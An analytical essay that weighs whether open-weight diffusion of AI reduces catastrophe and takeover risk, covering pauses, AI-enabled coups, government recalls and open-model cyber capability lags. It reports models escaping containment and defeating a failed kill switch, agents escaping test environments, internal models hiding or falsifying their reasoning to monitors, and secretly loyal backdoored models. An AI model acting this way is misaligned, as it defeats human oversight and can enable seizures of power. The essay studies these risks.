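It is less clear how much the delay achieved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project modeled the effect and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits.

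A different kind of pause does better in the group's model. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

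The delay would postpone dangerous AI by an estimated two or three days, but Anthropic mainly wanted the six weeks for safety work. If engineers use that time to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely postpones dangerous AI. However, Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

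The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a leading developer can lead a slowdown at all. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract recruits and customers, putting pressure on competitors to copy them. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic induces other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and thinks even the best practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, having few actors makes stopping possible but gives each of them little reason to stop for long.

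### A holder seizes power

Premise 1 needs an explanation of how a company or official with powerful AI could take over a country that has courts, elections and an army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) give one in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought.

Nobody can carry out a coup alone. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to keep the state running, and enough other people have to stand aside. In August 1991 the Soviet hardliners' coup collapsed after the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Needing so many helpers also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, that chance rises to about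 90 percent.

AI can make human helpers unnecessary. A head of state might staff the army and the ministries with AI systems because they are cheaper and faster than people, and might have them built to obey the head of state rather than the law. Davidson and colleagues call such systems singularly loyal. No one would have to plan a coup at this stage. Each replacement removes someone who could have refused an illegal order, until the leader no longer needs anyone's consent.

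The loyalty can also be secret. The head of an AI project could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve that person when an opportunity came. An army that bought the model for its drones or command systems would be installing software loyal to the plotter. When AI does most of the work of building its successors, a secretly loyal model can also build the same loyalty into them, and the people nominally in charge of the project may never find it.

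Exclusive access gives a small group the means to get that far. The people who run the leading project could have AI that is far better than any human at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, while everyone else has weaker systems. They could run thousands or millions of copies on the project's computers. If AI automates AI research, a modest lead could grow quickly, and outsiders might not know how strong the group had become.

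These mechanisms reinforce one another. Exclusive access helps a plotter build AI systems with secret loyalties that auditors will miss, and replacing people with AI puts those systems where they can do the most damage. Today's AI can't replace an army, so the danger depends on future capabilities and on governments choosing to deploy them. But if a government waits until AI is that capable before acting, the person it needs to restrain may already control the AI.

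Diffusion would help most against exclusive access. If rival companies, legislators, journalists and other governments have AI of similar strength, they can look for signs of a plot, find the security flaws the plotters would exploit and see through the plotters' propaganda. This works only if their AI is close enough in strength to the plotters' AI, which may include unreleased models.

Diffusion helps less against secret loyalties. Publishing a model's weights would let thousands of outsiders examine it, but nobody knows how to reliably detect a well-hidden loyalty in billions of numbers. Armies may also use unpublished systems. A secretly loyal model with open weights could also end up in many more places than one that stayed with its developer.

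Diffusion does almost nothing to stop replacement, and could make it easier. A general still commands a robot army even if every citizen has a good model on a laptop. A company that hosts a model can refuse to let a president use it to plan arrests, but not if the president has downloaded the weights and retrained the model to obey. For a dictator whose country could never train a frontier model, open weights might be the easiest way to get loyal AI staff.

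Davidson and colleagues recommend measures much narrower than broad diffusion. Developers would forbid their models to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not affect the whole army. These measures are all compatible with hosted access. The argument supports premise 1 well, but it favors spreading AI among institutions that can restrain one another, most of which don't need the public to have the weights.

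### A government captures the holder

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can intervene. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It announced the shutdown of both models the same day, while its other models stayed available. The government cited its national security authorities but did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic inferred that officials were worried about a jailbreak, and said the few vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were already known.

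A supporter of concentrated control could call this a success. The government thought a model was dangerous, knew whom to call and had it offline within hours. If the jailbreak had enabled attacks on hospitals, few people would have minded the missing explanation. Officials may also have known things they couldn't put in a letter. Almost everything public about the alleged flaw comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in calling it minor.

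But the same facts show that it took little more than an official's suspicion to shut down a service used worldwide. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Testers had spent thousands of hours on them, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weakness, according to *US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026), but the directive covered only Anthropic's two models.

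The episode shows that the government had the means to capture Anthropic, which would mean officials using their authority over the company for their own ends, such as punishing a critic, helping a favored competitor or watching opponents. There is no evidence that they did so here. But a government with those aims could have sent the same letter, and Anthropic would have had the same evening to decide whether to obey.

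Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Legislatures are often that slow, but the June directive was faster. Until a legislature passes rules for such orders, the executive branch has the quickest tools, and those tools have the fewest checks.

Amodei still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including models a company uses only internally. He asks for a well-defined administrative process, so that decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He expects many problems but still prefers giving the government this power to letting companies weigh the public's interest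 against their own. If contested judgment calls are unavoidable, a published standard and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, but officials would keep a lot of discretion.

Open weights would have protected users from this recall order, but they would protect users from justified recalls just as well.

### The developer loses control of its own system

A government can order a company to stop its AI, but the company may not be able to do so in time. OpenAI's September incident is a useful test because the company had just rewritten its emergency procedures. Under the rules it announced in August, monitoring tools were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the work immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*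 (2026).

On September 20 a model in training got around its network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot to help finish a task. Luo reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not work, and staff were confused about whether to pause. They shut the job down by hand two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch in its headline. The monitors had also missed earlier attempts, and one system that might have caught them did not cover that training environment.

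OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. According to EconoTimes, a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. But most of the September delay came before anybody carried out such an instruction, and a faster switch doesn't shorten an argument about whether to use it. A more relevant change is that the work now pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. OpenAI also tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape, and it does not claim that the barriers are unbreakable.

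Inspection has had gaps as well. Outsiders knew which company held the AI but depended on that company to learn what the AI had done. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that an OpenAI agent had entered a system connected with the country's public health insurance in June and that OpenAI had told the government only in September. By mid-September the company had found about 24 incidents of misbehavior by its agents, and Luo notes that the count was still rising. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments. Employees can flag incidents for publication, but the company's own Safety Advisory Group handles their disagreements about disclosure.

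This is good evidence for premise 2 but much weaker evidence for diffusion. OpenAI noticed the September escape because it monitors its own servers, and it ended the escape because it could turn them off. A person who runs a similar model on rented computers may have no monitoring and no procedure for handling an escape. If the model copies itself elsewhere, nobody may know it has escaped. Diffusion would help only if having many other AIs made an escaped one easier to contain.

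The incidents undermine one argument for concentration, that careful companies can safely build AI that careless people can't. The companies under the closest supervision also have the strongest models, including some they haven't released, so their accidents could be the most serious. If a developer can't control its AI, supervision mainly helps the government learn sooner that something has gone wrong.

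### One fault affects everyone

The June shutdown affected every customer of the two models at once, whatever they used them for. A bug, a cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a strike at a data center could do the same without government involvement. Ordinary shortages can also limit access. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui.

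Such failures get worse as more of society depends on the same system. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The fault was accidental, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one by one. If hospitals used one company's AI to schedule staff, check prescriptions and order supplies, a similar mistake could interrupt all three at once.

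Safety measures can add to this risk. OpenAI designed Control Room so that frontier research models stop producing output if it becomes unavailable. That is sensible for research, because an unsupervised model is more dangerous than an idle one. But anyone who could disable Control Room could stop all that research at once. A hospital would want its systems to keep running after losing contact with the supervisor, but that design is easier to abuse.

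A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model is safe from the developer's outages, but its copy has the same flaws as every other copy. The developer can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it. Having many owners of one model doesn't protect against shared flaws the way having several different models does.

Even two independent suppliers would help a great deal. If each is unavailable on one day in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, both are unavailable on about one day in ten thousand. Their failures would be related if both companies rented the same data centers or received the same government order. A hospital could prepare for that by keeping a weaker open model as a backup, which requires some diffusion, but not of models close to the frontier.

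### How few is too few?

If fewer holders are easier to supervise, the logical end point is one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*

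The best argument for a single project is that it could pause development without losing to another Western company. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and nine months ahead of China. It can pause for two months before the rival overtakes it, whereas a merger of the American companies could pause for nine. The merged project could also combine their safety researchers, and Washington could negotiate with Beijing about one project rather than several.

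The nine months depend on China keeping to its old pace. A government-backed Western project would look like a bid for military dominance, and China might respond by spending more, cooperating less or trying harder to steal the weights. Soldiers and intelligence agencies could guard one site better than companies guard several, but a thief who got in could steal the combined work of every Western laboratory. Hadshar and Davidson consider the overall effects on racing and security unclear.

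They tentatively oppose a single project because it would concentrate power. Its leaders would have exclusive access to its models by design, whereas competing companies have reasons to sell their models widely and to expose one another's misconduct. No rival would have AI strong enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties. If the government ran the project, it would also be supervising itself. The June directive came from outside Anthropic, and Anthropic could publicly dispute it. A manager in a secret government project probably couldn't publicly dispute such an order, or a much worse one.

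How much a merger gains depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. If a few more months would be enough, a merger might provide them. If Lifland is right that it takes many years, nine months is still far too short, and the West would have given up its internal checks without solving the problem. A law that stopped all American developers together would provide the same nine months without a merger. So a single project looks worthwhile only in the odd case where the government can't pass or enforce such a law but can run a frontier laboratory well.

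Several companies under one law therefore seem safer than one project, though every extra developer adds another chance of a serious accident. Going from one developer to two matters most, because it creates somebody outside the project who can understand what it is doing. But having several American companies gives little protection against the American government, which could give all of them the same order at once. That protection has to come from courts and legislators with their own technical staff, or from capable developers in other countries.

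A speed limit on AI development could make everyone safer, but it could also protect the leading developers from competition. Luo points out that these developers are the ones proposing a slowdown, and argues that who controls AI matters as much as whether it escapes control. A regulator would have to design the limit so that a newcomer with good safeguards could still catch up.

Anyone with access to a control mechanism can use it, whatever their purpose. An intruder with a stolen password could use Control Room to stop a job as quickly as a safety engineer could. The records that help Anthropic find jailbreaks could help a government find dissidents, and whoever has the authority to withdraw a dangerous model could also withdraw a useful one from political opponents. A government that builds these tools for a good purpose can't ensure that its successors will use them for the same purpose.

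## Whether spreading AI makes its holders weaker

Premise 3 says that spreading AI keeps any one actor from dominating. But publishing a model takes nothing away from anyone who already has a better one, unlike land reform, which gives families fields by breaking up a landlord's estate. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, everybody with suitable hardware gained a capable model, and OpenAI and Anthropic lost some customers at most.

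The developers with the strongest AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their leading models on their own servers. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are some months behind them. So far, diffusion has mostly added weaker actors, while the strong ones remain.

The total risk depends heavily on whether diffusion replaces strong actors or only adds weaker ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a few strong actors have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that spreading AI creates a separate 4 percent chance that some small actor causes one. If diffusion replaced the strong actors and cut their risk to 1 percent, the total would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If it left them as dangerous as before, the total would rise to 13.6 percent. An advocate can still argue that the new actors will restrain the old ones, but that restraint would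 have to cut the risk from the strong actors to about 6 percent just to keep the total at 10 percent.

### How far behind the open models are

Whether weaker actors can restrain stronger ones depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

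The test used 70 short hacking tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight typically required a security expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

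The researchers also ran a longer test, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was new. The headline result, a lag of 4 to 7 months, therefore slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is.

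AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its own costs may have differed.

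AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such networks and a model may stall because it loses track of a long job rather than because it can't hack. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, either. The study covers only hacking, so it doesn't measure how far open models lag in biology or persuasion.

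The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result by a different method, which combines many tests into one scale. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

The individual scores show why a lag measured in months can mislead. On one set of high school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5, which alone would suggest that diffusion had already made everybody equal. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1. PortBench is the better guide, because the mathematics tests are public and nearly every strong model gets close to full marks on them.

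CAISI also tested the models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far a model gets toward a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in time, but frontier models had improved unusually sharply during those months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this assessment. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers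 would not have had the same abilities.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it six or seven times. A modest difference in skill can produce a difference this big when an attack has many steps. If one failure ends a 32-step attack, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 72 percent of its attacks, while a model that gets each step right 93 percent of the time finishes about 10 percent.

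Later open models caught up with the frontier's spring jump. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 performs at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The newest result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one.

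| Open model | Measured by | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Three new simulated networks | 4 months to launch, 5 to open weights |

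### What a few months are worth

How much weaker a lag of several months makes an actor depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The best available figure is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length is the time a human expert would need, and a model counts as completing tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80 percent of the time. The figure measures only hacking skill, rather than general capability.

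If a skill doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 4-month lead multiplies it by about 1.8, and a 7-month lead by about 2.8. If an open model can reliably do a job that takes an expert one hour, frontier models can do jobs that take between about 1 hour 48 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes.

At the same rate, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months corresponded to a factor of about 2.4 to 4.4, so the open models narrowed the gap. But the frontier may now be advancing faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a factor of 2.5 to 5, which is slightly more than in 2025 even though the lag is shorter.

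These estimates have a large margin of error. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of those. The estimates also limit each model to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what it could do with more.

A steady lag between open and frontier models does not make anybody weaker, whatever the exact factor. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, both can do jobs almost six times as long after a year, while the frontier's relative lead stays the same.

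A factor of two or three could still allow some balance. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to help fend off OpenAI's runaway agents, so weaker AI can sometimes restrain stronger AI. But the lag is measured between models that outsiders can test, and a company trying to dominate would have more than its public model.

### What a download leaves behind

Anyone can copy Kimi K3, but they still need the computers to run it. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) notes that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty H200s, which are Nvidia data-center chips. CAISI used H200s and newer chips to run even GLM-5.2, a smaller model.

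Renting solves this problem for someone who needs one copy, but not for someone who wants to compete with a frontier company. Suppose a university can afford to run 20 copies of a model and a large AI company can afford to run 200,000. If both have the same weights, their copies are equally capable, but the company still has 10,000 times as many of them working.

The shortage of computing power hinders small attackers less, since one attempt at the simulated company network cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices. The shortage therefore protects the strong companies from rivals much better than it protects the public from small attackers, which is roughly the opposite of what the strategy needs.

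Downloads also leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes internal models at both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

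Mills doesn't give the size of the gap, and unnamed employees who want their companies to slow down may describe it in the most alarming terms. But the proof is public, and the employees are in a position to know how large the gap is. If they are right, a company with its best internal model is actually more than 4 to 7 months ahead of a person with a downloaded model.

The companies' caution may also widen the gap. Staff at both are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, perhaps selling finished products in fields such as science. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would give the model's owner an advantage that no outsider could measure. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is true, because the model could still escape or somebody inside the company could misuse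 it.

Keeping models internal could also slow the open developers, who seem to learn from public models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, a method that only works on models offered to customers.

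The Decoder suggests that such copying explains why Kimi K3 was good at general work but weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, so answers to them would be rare in the copied material. This was a reasonable guess in July, but GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro have since become good at hacking. Their developers either found a way past the blocks or can teach the skill without copying Claude. In the second case, secrecy would slow them less than the committee's finding implies.

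The advantage that spreads least may be the use of AI to build better AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that the research organization METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

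Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions are a small example of a frontier company keeping know-how to itself. Anthropic did report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but some colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old.

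Suppose a follower starts six months behind a leader, and the leader's pace then doubles. A year later, the leader has done two years of work at the old pace and the follower has done one, so the gap between them has tripled from 6 months of work to 18. But the calendar lag has grown only from 6 months to 9, because the leader passed the follower's present position nine months ago. AISI's measurements of the lag would therefore understate such a change. AISI found in December that the lag had broadly held, so its measurements don't show such a change yet, but they can't detect a lead that exists only in unreleased models.

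*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, uses the same facts to defend open weights. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks the most urgent danger is AI that improves itself until no one can contain it. Current open models aren't capable enough to start this, and the people who download them lack the enormous computing power it would take. The frontier companies have both the models and the computing power, and their lead is probably widening. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and thinks they can do so without banning open weights.

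This is a fairly convincing argument that open weights are not about to cause an uncontrollable takeover. But if open models are too far behind to start a runaway process, they probably couldn't stop one either. This undermines premise 3, that open weights will reduce the danger of a takeover, because they would do little to affect it. The argument also barely addresses the risk of a homemade weapon, which doesn't require AI that improves itself.

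Some of the balancing effect credited to open weights comes from having more developers. Moonshot has its own researchers and computers, and would compete with OpenAI almost as well if it offered Kimi only through its own servers. According to Astral Codex Ten, closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that open releases will end that lead.

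### Could diffusion slow the frontier?

Diffusion might still weaken the strongest companies, and not merely add more actors, by making frontier AI less profitable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Ball means this as a criticism, but people who fear superintelligence might welcome it because slower progress at the frontier would give everyone more time.

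The sooner a free model can match a new one, the less a developer can spend on the new model without losing money. Suppose the new model earns $1 billion a month until a free model can do the same work, and nothing afterwards. The developer can recover up to $10 billion if the free model takes ten months to arrive, but only $4 billion if it takes four.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that cheap substitutes don't necessarily deter investment. Linux does much of what Windows does and costs nothing, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. Stout also thinks Ball's position is inconsistent. If customers will keep paying for the best AI, free models that trail it are little threat, and if they switch, the best AI wasn't worth its price.

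The Linux example shows that money can move to other parts of an industry, but not that it keeps flowing into the frontier. If customers do switch, Ball's prediction comes true, though Stout doesn't mind because he regards it as ordinary competition. His better point is that which outcome occurs depends on how much customers value the last few months of progress. A company that wants help with email may not value them at all, while one defending a bank against new attacks may pay a great deal for them.

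The opposite claim is that diffusion speeds up frontier development by increasing competition. A developer that expects someone to release a free copy of its model in four months has a reason to finish the next one in three. Bostrom had a similar worry about openness, because he expected a closer race to leave less time for safety. If this is right, diffusion adds weaker actors but also makes the strong ones advance faster.

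Some evidence suggests that open models take business from closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found that open models are widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as frontier models. But the frontier companies kept growing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Open models got closer to the frontier over roughly the same period. Investors also put large sums into Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a month after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

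Investors also like open developers. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. So diffusion hasn't stopped investment in AI, but it may have reduced it, because the frontier companies might have grown even faster without free competitors.

The recent acceleration at Anthropic doesn't prove that spreading AI makes its holders stronger, either. If METR's tentative estimate is right, AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic would have had that assistance with or without rivals.

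Better evidence would come from comparing kinds of work. Open models caught up in everyday coding earlier than in advanced hacking. If Ball is right, frontier companies should have cut their prices for coding, and then their spending on it, while continuing to invest in skills where they still had no free competitor. If competition speeds up the frontier, they should instead have released better coding models sooner. Prices and release dates are public, but spending on each skill is not, so researchers would need the companies' internal records. Plans for future computing power would be especially useful if they showed what managers changed after a strong open model appeared unexpectedly.

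One effect could also follow the other. A company under pressure might release its next model early and then find it harder to finance the one after that. Or it might stop selling its best model and profit from using it internally, where a free copy of an earlier model would offer little competition. In that case, investment would continue and diffusion would have made the strongest AI less visible to the public.

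## The balance between attack and defense as AI spreads

If diffusion mostly adds new holders of AI and leaves the strong ones in place, its effect on safety depends heavily on how the new holders use AI. Premise 4 is that defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. If that is true, publishing a model such as GLM-5.3 makes hospitals and water companies harder to attack, even though criminals can download it too. Otherwise, publishing it makes them easier to attack.

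### What the balance measures

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why countries that only want to be safe still end up in arms races. Part of his answer was that weapons bought for protection can also threaten a neighbor, who then buys weapons too. This gets worse when attacking is easier than defending. Jervis measured this partly by how much a country has to spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Defense has the advantage if fifty cents is enough, and the country can protect itself without frightening anyone much, but if it takes two dollars, both countries have reason to keep arming and perhaps to strike first.

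Governments can badly misjudge the balance between attack and defense. In 1914, European leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches gave defenders the advantage for most of the war.

The balance compares the harm an attacker can do with an AI capability to the harm a defender can prevent with it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for the likelihood of an attack, the extent of the damage, or how difficult and inconvenient an attack is. If AI made break-ins rarer but far more damaging, the balance would favor defense when measured by likelihood and offense when measured by damage. For catastrophic risk, the damage from the worst attacks matters most.

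The balance between attack and defense differs by AI capability and by the kind of target. A model that finds software flaws greatly helps the maker of a web browser, who can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days. It does little for the owner of a factory controller whose manufacturer went bankrupt ten years ago, because nobody is left to write the fix. Attackers can use the model against both. A model that helps design proteins involves different attackers, defenders and targets.

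*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* questions whether it is useful to settle which side the balance favors, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is sensible advice for funders of security research, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights still has to consider which side the balance favors, because publication may itself shift it toward attack.

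### When both sides get better

Spreading AI may shift the balance between attack and defense even though it improves both. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks to show that when both sides invest more, the growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later.

In a land invasion, two countries with ten soldiers each can hardly hurt one another. With ten thousand soldiers each, the defender can't guard all of a long border, so the invader can send a large force through a gap. With several million each, the defender can guard the whole border, and the invader can't fit all its soldiers through any one place.

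When attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding software flaws, the change can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it independently. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore 100*x*(1 − *x*). This rises from 9 when *x* is 0.1 to a maximum of 25 when *x* is 0.5, then falls back to 9 when *x* is 0.9.

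Diffusion also changes how many people search for flaws. If ten attackers search independently, each with probability *x* of finding a given flaw, at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^10. At *x* = 0.1, that is about 65 percent. A single defender misses the flaw 90 percent of the time, so the attackers have about 59 usable flaws out of every 100. If ten defenders also search and share every fix, they all miss a given flaw about 35 percent of the time, and the number of usable flaws falls to about 23.

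| Who searches the program | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.3 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one defender | 9 | 21 | 25 | 9 |
| Ten attackers, one defender | 59 | 68 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten attackers, ten defenders who share fixes | 23 | 3 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

If the ten defenders keep their fixes to themselves, each is in the same position as the single defender in the second row. Sharing fixes matters more as the tools improve. When *x* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a lone defender becomes slightly worse off, while the number of usable flaws falls from 23 to about 3 for defenders who share.

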